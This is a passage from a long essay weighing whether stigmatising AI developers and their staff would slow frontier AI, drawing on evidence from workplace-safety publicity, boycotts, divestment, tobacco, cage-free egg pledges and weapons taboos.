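Stigma slows the company most when it affects many people besides the careful staff. In the second row, the company shrinks by a tenth, and stigma is worthwhile unless one careful researcher contributes as much to safety as leaving twenty positions unfilled. In the third row, almost everyone who quits is careful. The company loses half of its careful researchers but only 5.6% of its staff, so stigma does harm even if a careful researcher contributes only as much to safety as leaving one position unfilled.

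Replacement matters as much as who quits. If the company fills every vacancy, r is 1 and there is no delay, so the only effect is to remove careful people. AI that can do more of the research would push r towards 1, because the company could use it to replace the people who left. The same arithmetic applies to recruits who turn down a job.

### What careful staff can do

The value of v is in dispute. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a reckless company with ten employees who are seriously worried about losing control of AI. They have little political capital, so they can only do things that take few resources and don't get in anyone's way. They might gather evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, or do alignment research, with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. He thinks ten such people are much better than none, and usually advises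 people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more careful person adds less because it already has many.

If he is right, v is highest at the most reckless companies, which campaigners also have the most reason to attack. Some readers thought he was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder, and estimated the ten employees' share of computing power at about 0.3%. That reader thought they could still do useful research with it, but doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much else.

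Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that safety work overlaps with capabilities work, that the researchers cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that managers can move them to commercial projects. He also says that a company's safety team helps it attract idealistic recruits and lobby politicians. If he is right, driving safety staff out would make the company both slower and less dangerous.

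One reader replied that the company would hire somebody less worried and continue advertising its safety work. The reader also thought that people gradually absorb their colleagues' beliefs, so it helps to have someone who keeps saying that the technology could kill everyone. A warning from an engineer outside the safety team might be especially persuasive, since that engineer's job doesn't involve worrying about safety.

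Insiders can also blow the whistle. Ellen knew of no researcher who had done so while working at one of these companies. The same reader expected it to happen once systems became truly dangerous, but Ellen wanted employees to report existing harms, such as the use of copyrighted work as training data, well before then. Others speak out as they leave, and a reader of Shlegeris counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced their departure. Stigma might encourage more people to do this, but a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date.

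### Developers as witnesses

People often rely on experts to tell them whether something is dangerous, as they did with doctors on smoking and climatologists on global warming. Knight pointed out that many of the experts on AI are the people building it, and regretfully concluded that campaigners might depend on good relations with them. Miller also relies on their testimony, citing a 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by many leading scientists and executives, as proof that the danger is widely accepted.

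Their testimony is less united than Miller suggested. He acknowledged that Yann LeCun disagreed and that Altman had begun to play down the danger. Another commenter pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg was promising everyone a personal superintelligence without mentioning extinction.

Campaigners can reply that the old warnings are on record and that independent scientists such as Bengio will keep giving new ones, but only insiders can describe systems that the companies have not released. Stigma could also make insiders less candid, because executives who admit to a 10% risk of catastrophe give campaigners a quotation to use against them.

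### Conflict and enmity

Andrew Critch (2026), in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, worries that hostility harms everyone's judgement. He distinguishes conflict from enmity because people in conflict can still look for a solution that suits both sides, while enemies generally do not. If activists keep telling two groups that each wants to destroy the other, the groups become more likely to believe it and act on it, which could end in catastrophe when powerful AI is involved.

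Critch's example is a public message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, claiming that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch thought the claim was untrue and was surprised that so few people asked whether making it was wise. His argument matters most if the AI race is a stag hunt, because convincing both sides that they are enemies would then make a pause harder to reach.

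Some readers answered that enmity can be one-sided, and that if the companies already treat the public as an enemy, people who refuse to see it are easier to exploit. *How to think about enemies*, which uses Greenpeace as its example, similarly criticises nice, clever people who keep losing because they feel guilty about regarding any group as an enemy. Another reader argued that officials who expect Altman and Amodei to cooperate need to know how badly the two get on, even if saying so adds to the ill will.

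Critch accepts that people sometimes need to be warned about their enemies, but asks speakers to consider how often and how publicly they give such warnings. This advice is reasonable for campaigners who want an agreement, but less useful to those who believe that an agreement is impossible and that the companies will stop only if governments force them to.

### When the accusation is false

Ben Pace, who has protested outside AI companies and supports some stigma, told Miller that he would not call most of their employees evil. He thought they were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but that many would not do terrible things in other circumstances. Calling someone evil encourages others to shun them, so he felt he would owe that person a great deal if he was wrong. Miller thought Pace was using a euphemism in an emergency. He said that stigma always carries some risk of injustice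 and that campaigners who will not take that risk look unsure of their own warnings.

Drake Thomas, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, believes his work reduces the danger overall but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. He said most people at AI companies are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying their best. Miller called this special pleading and said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion.

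Thomas replied that the number of possible deaths tells us little about the character of someone who does not expect them. Pace thought Thomas was too lenient on employees, because people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owe something to its victims. Thomas then agreed that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a fair charge. Both are serious accusations, and they are much easier than "evil" to support or refute with evidence about what a person knew and did.

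Some personal attacks are wrong. The 2026 post *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* claimed that Altman was not worried because he had no children and was having a bunker built. One reader pointed out that his son was born in February 2025, and others that a bunker would not protect him from extinction. Another reader, who does not like Altman, predicted that the post would convince almost nobody at OpenAI because people who know him would see how uncharitable it was. The same reader thought parts of it might persuade the general public, so campaigners may have to choose which audience to address.

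### Condemning the act, the company or its leaders

The LessWrong user TsviBT suggested condemning people's actions but not their character. Campaigners could call the work evil, or tell researchers that they will share responsibility if they ignore expert warnings and everyone dies. But telling someone they are evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. TsviBT cited a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of local hooligans, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead.

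One of Critch's readers raised a related worry, that people who are often called murderers may come to see themselves that way and behave worse, while friends who might have changed their minds give up trying. Critics can say they condemn the work and not the person, but an engineer who hears that the work is evil may feel just as insulted.

Knight would target chief executives, who have less public sympathy than their staff. The suffragette Lady Constance Lytton similarly described policemen and prison guards as very good people and blamed their leaders. Thomas would focus on specific acts, such as a company breaking its commitments or employees taking roles that violate their stated principles. These charges are easier to prove, and a company can respond to them by changing what it does.

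But chief executives can ignore their critics, and condemning a whole company also affects its safety team. In the selection model, a campaign aimed only at leaders would probably cause few people of either kind to quit. Such a campaign would therefore do little damage to the company's safety work, but would slow the company only if the leaders changed course or a government stepped in.

### Sparing safety work

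*Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asks effective altruists (EAs) not to criticise safety staff for their choice of employer unless those staff ask for feedback. It describes someone at a San Francisco Bay Area party teasing a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation. The post argues that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, and that people resent unsolicited advice. It adds that nobody knows which approach to safety will work, so people who are trying in good faith should not turn on each other.

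Most of the replies disagreed. One reader said nobody would wait to be asked for an opinion if a friend planned to drive drunk. Another argued that under the proposed norm, people who suspected fraud at FTX would have kept quiet around its staff. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, a major donor to effective altruism, defrauded its customers. The same reader thought criticism is useful to both sides, because employees learn what others think of their work and critics learn whether the employees have a good answer. A third reader had met an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50% but did not seem to have thought much about safety.

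The writer then clarified that it was fair to tell safety staff that their approach would fail or that they should work elsewhere, but not to dismiss them as unserious because of their employer. That leaves a request for courtesy that most campaigners could accept.

Deciding who counts as safety staff is harder. One reader warned that companies could recruit idealists by labelling commercial jobs as safety work. A participant who had opposed ostracism in the 2022 debate said four years later that its supporters had been closer to the truth, but that both sides should first have asked whether alignment research could be clearly separated from capabilities research. If it cannot, campaigners would have to look at each person's work before deciding whether to spare them, which is possible among acquaintances but not in a mass campaign.

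### A public statement instead of a resignation

In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau suggested asking worried employees to speak out instead of quitting. Under their proposal, those who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race would say so publicly and press their employer to let colleagues do the same. Other people who worry about AI would praise those who speak and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join a company and stay silent. Bagiński and Buteau argued that no one can organise a stop without knowing who would support it, and that a statement is more believable if the speaker sacrifices something to make it.

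Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed the idea. He thought a ban had almost no political chance, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers and reduce safety researchers' influence. He preferred to raise concerns in internal memos and discussions.

Soares replied that several elected officials had noticed the companies were not asking anyone to stop them. He thought even twelve respected people at one company could make it easier for their colleagues to speak. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind agreed, and described feeling a vague fear of speaking publicly there, often with nothing concrete to be afraid of.

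Bagiński and Buteau's proposal is still a form of reputational pressure. One critic called it an attempted threat, and another expected that once such a norm took hold, people would have to make ever more extreme statements to satisfy it. Buteau answered that nobody is entitled to his respect, so withholding it threatens no one, but an employee who opposes a ban might still see it as a threat.

Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. Within a year, more than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked only for the tools needed to slow down, and two of the companies endorsed it, so it does not prove him wrong. It does show that many employees will take a public position if the wording is moderate and their colleagues sign too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines,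 wrote in a comment on the statement's website that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

Some coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described it accurately, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Campaigners might welcome that simplification, but it also helps explain why companies try to control what their employees say in public.

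*OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* proposes instead that staff stay but put in as little effort as they can. Many readers found this dishonest, since anyone who objects to OpenAI can leave. One also predicted that only some employees would take part, which would make the systems less safe without slowing their development. A public statement avoids that problem because careful staff can keep doing their jobs well, but it does not directly slow the company.

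### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is moral, and no study can settle whether an engineer deserves contempt. The rest depends largely on four questions of fact:

1. **Do companies yield?** Miller needs reputational pressure to work on companies that can afford to ignore their critics. Knight doubts that it does.
2. **Do technologies stop?** Miller credits stigma with helping to restrict chemical weapons and landmines. It may have mattered less than law, cost or military usefulness.
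3. **Do shamed people leave?** The selection model depends on how many quit, which ones, and how easily the company replaces them. Studies of workers in other stigmatised jobs offer some clues.
4. **Does the public follow?** Harsh condemnation could spread the campaigners' alarm or turn people against them, particularly after attacks such as the Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house, which Qureshi (2026) mentions as an example of populist anger about AI turning violent.

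## Whether public shaming changes companies and industries

Miller and Knight disagree about whether companies that can safely ignore their critics ever give in to them. Researchers have studied how factories, restaurant chains, banks and tobacco firms responded to public pressure. Campaigners mostly asked those companies to change how they did business, whereas PauseAI wants AGI developers to stop the work they exist to do.

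### Naming dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that shaming works comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 it began routinely sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines after inspections that ended in fines of at least $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Its director called this "regulation by shaming".

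The agency did not disclose these cutoffs, which allowed the economist Matthew Johnson to run something close to an experiment. A factory fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each kind of factory. It left out later inspections prompted by an accident or complaint, because publicity might change how many people complain.

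After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a drop of 73%. Serious accidents also became less common. Johnson later estimated that one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). His 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of 40 or more, so the number of inspections a press release can match is less certain than the improvement in safety.

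Shame may not be the whole explanation, because managers also learned from a press release that inspectors were active nearby and that the fines could be large. But the agency's former director said company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press release more than the fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. One flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after the agency publicised its violations.

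Johnson found that workplaces improved only where unions were strong, even if the workplace itself had no union. He thinks bad publicity gave workers an argument to use against their employers, but that employers acted only if workers had enough power to use it. If so, AI campaigners may achieve more by reaching engineers, who are hard to replace, than by reaching the general public.

The comparison with AI is limited because the factories had broken the law, an official inspector had documented it, and managers of nearby factories who read about a missing guardrail could install one within days. Accusing an AI developer of breaking a safety law or its own published commitment is similar. But training a more capable model is usually legal, and no cheap repair would satisfy campaigners who object to it.

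### Protests and boycotts

Protests can cost a company's shareholders money, at least briefly. Between 1962 and 1990, the New York Times reported 342 protests against American companies whose daily share prices are on record. On average, the company's shares did about 1% worse than the wider market's movements would predict, measured from 20 days before each protest to five days after it. The figure drops to 0.4% without the 68 protests that coincided with other major company news.

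Each extra paragraph of New York Times coverage went with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points, but the number of protesters made no clear difference. Investors reacted most to protests about the treatment of workers or consumers, and less when the company had already had a lot of coverage, probably because the protest told them little they didn't know. This is discouraging for anyone protesting against OpenAI or Google, because investors read about these companies every day and have already heard extinction warnings from the industry's own executives.

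A lower share price does not guarantee better conduct. In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian staff, and activists responded with protests and a boycott. The return on the company's shares that January was 26% below what was expected, although there was no sign that sales had dropped. Shareholders pressed for a policy against discrimination, but activists and investors were still criticising the company's employment policies in 2002.

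In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, Brayden King (2008) examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that media attention made concessions more likely. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, describes a related analysis of 133 boycotts against 177 companies, in which about 25% of the boycotts won something.

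Lost sales do not seem to explain these respectable success rates. Companies whose sales had been falling were no more likely to concede, but those already struggling with their public image were. King concluded that executives fear for their reputation more than for their revenue. A boycott can also prompt the company's supporters to buy more, which Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* calls a "buycott". According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King has since wondered whether boycotts have become so common that companies would do better to wait for the public to move on.

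Companies can also answer critics without meeting their demands. King's *Keeping Up Appearances* describes companies that respond to boycotts by doing more good works that improve their image. An AI developer could similarly fund safety fellowships while training its next model on schedule.

Boycotts may damage a company's political influence more than its sales. Boycotted companies donate less to election campaigns, and politicians return a larger share of their donations. This could help campaigners who want a treaty or a law even if the company concedes nothing, because a politician who is embarrassed to take a developer's money may also be less willing to take its advice.

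### Why selling shares barely matters

Miller expected investors to abandon AI companies as they had abandoned tobacco and weapons companies. But when an investor sells shares, somebody else buys them, and the company does not have to return any money. The sale affects the company only if the share price falls far enough to raise its cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for supplying money. Some projects are then no longer worth funding.

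Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate that divestment hardly changes this cost. The formula in Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides of the same title is short enough to work through:

extra cost of capital ≈ m × d × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²)

Here m is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, about 6%. The targeted companies make up a fraction d of the stock market, and investors who refuse to hold them own a fraction g of all the money invested. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market, with 1 meaning perfectly in step.

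Berk and van Binsbergen used real figures for ethical investing in the United States. Ethical funds held about 2% of the money, the companies they avoided made up 27% of the market, and the correlation was 0.93. The result is

6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%.

A company that raised $10 billion would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year to satisfy its investors, which is too little to affect any decision.

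The number is so small for two reasons. The other 98% of investors can absorb what the ethical funds sell by increasing their holdings only slightly. They also want little compensation for doing so, because the shares move almost in step with the rest of the market and therefore add little risk to a large portfolio.

AI companies might differ in both respects. The last row of the table uses invented figures for a much stronger boycott, in which investors holding a tenth of all money avoid companies worth 40% of the market, and those companies' shares move less closely with other shares.

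| Share of money that refuses to invest | Targeted share of the market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Extra return needed each year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.0044 | $0.44 million |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.0079 | $0.79 million |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.11 | $11 million |
| 10% (invented) | 40% | 0.70 | 0.14 | $14 million |

Even in the last case, a developer expecting large profits from its next model would not cancel that model to save $14 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that investors who refuse to hold the targeted shares would have a substantial effect only if they owned more than 80% of the market.

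They also checked how real share prices changed when companies joined or left FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Prices rose by about a quarter of a percent when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

AI developers raise a lot of new money, so investors can refuse to provide it as well as sell existing shares. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing new funding achieves much either when a project looks profitable, because other investors will fund it. They suggest keeping or buying shares and using the votes that come with them. This is harder at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, because their founders control most of the votes.

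### What a long-lasting stigma costs

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, found a much larger effect in industries that many people have long considered immoral. They studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, using share returns from 1965 to 2006. Institutions such as pension funds and universities held fewer shares in these companies than in comparable ones. Institutions overall owned about 23% of these companies, compared with 28% of similar companies in other industries.

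Investors who did buy the shares earned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points more a month than on comparable companies, or roughly 3% a year. The companies' valuations were 15 to 20% lower, which Hong and Kacperczyk translate into an extra return of about 2% a year. At that rate, a company would need to earn another $200 million a year on every $10 billion its shareholders supplied. That extra return is more than 400 times what Berk and van Binsbergen calculated for ethical funds.

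Not all of the gap is due to stigma. Tobacco companies faced ruinous lawsuits, and investors wanted higher returns for that risk. Tobacco shares may also have done well because the lawsuits turned out better than people expected, although the other sin stocks still returned about 2.5% a year more than their peers. Still, the result suggests that, unlike a brief wave of selling, a norm kept up for decades by pension funds and universities can cost a company a significant amount of money.

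The stigma did not put the companies out of business. They borrowed more and relied less on shareholders, probably because outsiders can see who owns a company more easily than who lends to it. The low share prices gave investors who did not mind the stigma a reason to buy.

Making capital scarce can also backfire. Polluting companies tend to become dirtier when investors push them towards financial distress and cleaner when money is easier to get. An AI developer short of money might likewise cut safety research before the product that brings in revenue, although nobody has tested this.

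### South Africa and fossil fuels

Campaigners for divestment often cite the boycott of apartheid South Africa. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold their shares in companies operating there. Hong and Kacperczyk report that Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found almost no effect on South African markets or on American companies with operations in the country, partly because those operations were a small part of the companies' business. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* quotes the 1999 study's suggestion that the boycott mainly moved shares to "more indifferent investors and countries".

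The campaign may still have helped in other ways. Congress passed sanctions in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, and Chase Manhattan and the Bank of Boston stopped making new loans in South Africa. A bank that stops lending can do more harm than a university that sells shares if the borrower has few other lenders.

In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury reached a similar view of campaigns against oil, gas and coal companies. They estimated that universities and public pension funds could sell at most $240–600 billion of oil and gas shares, which other investors would readily buy. They expected a larger effect on coal companies because their shares were harder to sell. Shares in private AI companies are also hard to sell, but a company that goes public, as Anthropic is preparing to do, can reach far more buyers who are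 indifferent to the stigma.

Ansar and colleagues thought stigma was a much greater danger to the fossil fuel industry than the sale of its shares and debt. Stigma could put off recruits, suppliers and customers, and make politicians reluctant to be seen with the companies. Caldecott told Mongabay (*Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry*, 2013) that every divestment campaign they reviewed had successfully lobbied for restrictive legislation.

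That is the strongest evidence here for Miller's idea that stigma leads to law, but it is hard to know how much divestment contributed. The campaigns they reviewed were large enough to be remembered, and the public anger that persuaded universities to sell probably also influenced legislators. Their warning about fossil fuels was a forecast in a report funded by the environmental group WWF-UK, and a decade later the world was burning more oil and gas than when they made it.

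### Tobacco

Campaigners can claim the most success against the tobacco industry, and that took decades. The American Cancer Society was warning about smoking by 1947, but most people heard little about the link with cancer until *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952. The companies responded with their own advertising and research, which held off public hostility for about another decade.

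In 1964 a committee convened by the US surgeon general concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Congress required warnings on packets the following year, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television in 1971. Health organisations sold their tobacco shares in the 1980s. Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million worth, citing the dangers of smoking and how companies marketed cigarettes to teenagers.

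Lawsuits cost the tobacco companies more than any other form of pressure. Mississippi sued them in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers, other states followed, and the industry settled in the late 1990s. Some public pension funds sold their tobacco shares around this time, which added to the stigma, but they did so partly because the threat of regulation had made the shares a riskier investment.

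About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and roughly 10% do now. Nobody can say how much of that fall stigma caused, because taxes, smoking bans, health warnings and lawsuits came in over the same years and reinforced one another. For example, a ban on smoking in offices makes smoking look antisocial, and people who see it that way are more willing to vote for bans.

The tobacco companies survived. Ansar and colleagues report that only about 80 of more than 1,000 organisations that might have sold their tobacco shares did so on a large scale, and describe the industry's cash flows as booming. Campaigners greatly reduced smoking in the United States but did not persuade the major cigarette companies to stop selling cigarettes.

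Anyone hoping to repeat the tobacco campaign with AI would have less time and a harder case to make. Three decades passed between the surgeon general's report and Mississippi's lawsuit, longer than many campaigners think they have. Smokers also had a selfish reason to quit, since they were the ones getting cancer, whereas giving up ChatGPT does not make a person noticeably safer from superintelligence. And the case against tobacco rested on deaths that had already happened, which made it possible to count the harm and sue for the cost.

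### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have won concessions much faster. Elmore gave the Humane League as an example of useful outside pressure. The group and its allies asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies that agreed got good publicity, while those that refused risked protests outside their restaurants and photographs of their suppliers' sheds.

In 2015 McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and hundreds of other companies made similar promises. McDonald's reached its American target early, in 2024. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than one in ten in 2015 to about four in ten by 2024. Voters in Massachusetts and California also approved laws against selling eggs from caged hens, so the pledges were not the only cause of the increase.

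The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that the Humane League founded, tracks whether companies keep their pledges. By its 2024 count, they had fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges that had fallen due. That is a very good record for promises that mostly had no legal force, but the count gives a small hotel chain the same weight as a supermarket, which sells far more eggs. Several large American grocers, including Kroger, have postponed or weakened their targets.

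Supermarkets also have a harder time complying. A restaurant can add a few cents to the price of breakfast without anybody noticing, while a supermarket sells cage-free eggs beside cheaper ones and its customers can choose between them. King's work points to the same weakness in voluntary campaigns more generally. They depend on media coverage and companies can easily weaken them, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), which reports that campaigners do better when they work with government.

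Even so, the egg campaign had almost everything in its favour. Its demand was simple, and outsiders could check whether companies had met it. The companies had famous brands and customers who could eat elsewhere. They could also give in without changing their basic business, and McDonald's still sells the same breakfasts.

### Asking a company to give up its main business

AGI developers have famous brands too, and their customers can leave. The think tank AIER argues that the success of a boycott depends on how much time, money or quality people lose by switching to the nearest substitute. Someone who dislikes OpenAI can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes, which makes a boycott easy to join. The money then goes to Anthropic or Google, though, so customers can punish one developer for behaving worse than its rivals but cannot easily punish all of them for developing frontier AI.

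The larger difference is what the company would have to give up. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and half of that depends on models it has yet to build. An open-ended halt would cost its shareholders about $500 billion. If each protest permanently lowered the share price by 1%, or $10 billion, the company would have to expect fifty protests before stopping became cheaper. If the protesters wanted only a month's delay for outside testing, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion, one protest would be enough. These figures are invented, but a real developer would face a similar imbalance.

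This helps explain the appeal of Stop the AI Race's first demand, that companies promise to pause if every other major lab does. The promise is clear and public, and it requires almost nothing of a company on the day it signs. Campaigners could use the same kind of pressure to get companies to publish their safety tests, admit independent evaluators or honour commitments they have already made. Some of these steps would make a pause easier to arrange.

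Companies occasionally give up expensive projects. In the 1970s and 1980s, protesters on Long Island shifted the debate over a new nuclear plant at Shoreham from electricity supply to the safety of nearby residents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania strengthened their case. Costs rose until the local power company abandoned the project. But it remained a power company, whereas a developer founded to build AGI would lose much of its reason to exist if it stopped. Google and Meta have other businesses and could stop more easily, at least in principle.

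Outside support mattered at Shoreham and elsewhere. Campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s benefited when they chose highly visible targets and had either government help or heavy media scrutiny. AI campaigners therefore have good reason to pair any shaming with a specific bill or regulation that politicians can act on.

Campaigners don't choose their targets at random, so all the success rates here may not apply to other companies. Protesters have tended to target large, poorly performing companies, and opponents of sweatshops targeted firms with strong brands and good reputations to lose. Newspapers also report only some campaigns. If there were four boycotts that no national newspaper covered for every one in King's sample, and one in twenty of the uncovered boycotts succeeded, the overall success rate would be about 11% rather than 37%.

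The bias can also make boycotts look less effective than they are, because some companies give in privately as soon as someone threatens one, which leaves campaigners to fight the more stubborn companies in public. Johnson's study largely avoids both problems because the size of a fine decided which workplaces got the publicity, but it covers only violations and serious accidents at nearby workplaces, which employers could reduce without giving up their business. PauseAI picked the AGI developers because it thinks they are dangerous, not because they looked likely to give in, so it should expect a lower success rate than campaigners who could choose easier targets.

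## Whether stigma has stopped weapons and technologies

Companies rarely abandon their core business because people disapprove of it, but governments have sometimes renounced whole classes of weapon, and a few technologies have stalled after a public outcry. Miller cites chemical weapons, landmines and human cloning to show that stigma can have these effects. However, PauseAI wants developers to stop building a technology, whereas some of the best-known taboos forbid only the use of a weapon.

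### Poison gas

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to fire shells filled with poison gas, before any army had done so on a large scale. Both sides used gas in the First World War anyway, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the early ban still mattered, because it marked gas as a separate and uncivilised kind of weapon before armies could get used to it.

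The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many governments kept stockpiles in case they needed to retaliate. They did not agree to stop making and owning chemical weapons until 1993. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's view that such weapons were fairly easy to outlaw once the public was horrified.

In the Second World War, neither side made significant use of gas on European battlefields, although both had plenty. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) calls this the first time that armies left a weapon unused after it had succeeded in the previous war. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a 1949 account in which Hitler held back because he feared the Allies would gas Germany. Italy had gassed Ethiopians a few years earlier, and Japan used gas in China, where its opponents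 could not retaliate with gas. Price objects that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. He thinks disapproval had also made generals reluctant to prepare for gas warfare.

The restraint has held fairly well since then, though Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s, again against people who could not retaliate. By 2023, every member of the 1993 treaty with a declared stockpile had destroyed it. But many of these governments had other powerful weapons, and Allison and colleagues cite research showing that countries become much less interested in gas and germ warfare once they have nuclear weapons.

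### The bomb

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as an unwritten prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It hardly existed in 1945, when about 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1956, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still expected the whole world to accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

Tannenwald credits several groups with preventing this. President Truman put the bomb under civilian control, and in 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category. A petition to ban the bomb, launched in 1950, quickly collected 500 million signatures. The Soviet Union encouraged it to discredit America's arsenal. The United States resisted a ban throughout. The superpower stalemate became important only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared, so Tannenwald doubts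 that fear of retaliation explains everything.

If she is right, AI campaigners need people to see superintelligence as different in kind from ordinary software. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations makes that distinction in law, but it is much less vivid than a mushroom cloud.

Evidence for a public nuclear taboo depends on how researchers ask about it. By 2015, only 46% of Americans still thought dropping atomic bombs on Japan had been right. But that July, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed Americans an invented news story in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60% approved of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill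 20,000 American soldiers. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans had not developed a moral taboo.

Allison and colleagues found more reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to choose between pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. They randomly varied the weapon, the number of deaths and the chance of success. People chose the nuclear option about 33% of the time, against the 50% expected if the type of weapon made no difference. When a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one only 65%, 76% still chose the non-nuclear strike.

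These results are compatible because the scenarios differed. Sagan and Valentino offered no option that spared both the civilians and the soldiers, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues usually offered another weapon, and both of their adversaries had nuclear arsenals. People seem willing to respect a taboo when they have another way to get what they want, and much less willing when respecting it would mean thousands of deaths on their own side.

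Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, suggest that ordinary polls measure considered opinions, while scenario experiments measure emotional attitudes. This is a reason to be cautious about polls that show support for a pause, since the 60 to 80% support that Elmore quotes might fall if the question described China overtaking the United States.

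No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine countries together own about 12,000 warheads. Companies could likewise keep building superintelligence if the stigma covered only its use. That stigma would come too late if such a system could escape before anyone deployed it.

### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws making, owning and using anti-personnel mines. Its members have destroyed more than 53 million of them, according to the body that represents those members, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026). The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States, which never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new landmines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred banned mines only to Ukraine, in 2024. It had no legal obligation to hold back, so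 this is good evidence that the stigma mattered.

The restraint weakened when some members felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) reports that all five had joined between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia, which had never joined, was using mines widely. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not allow suspension. In December 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew most of his country's restrictions on mines.

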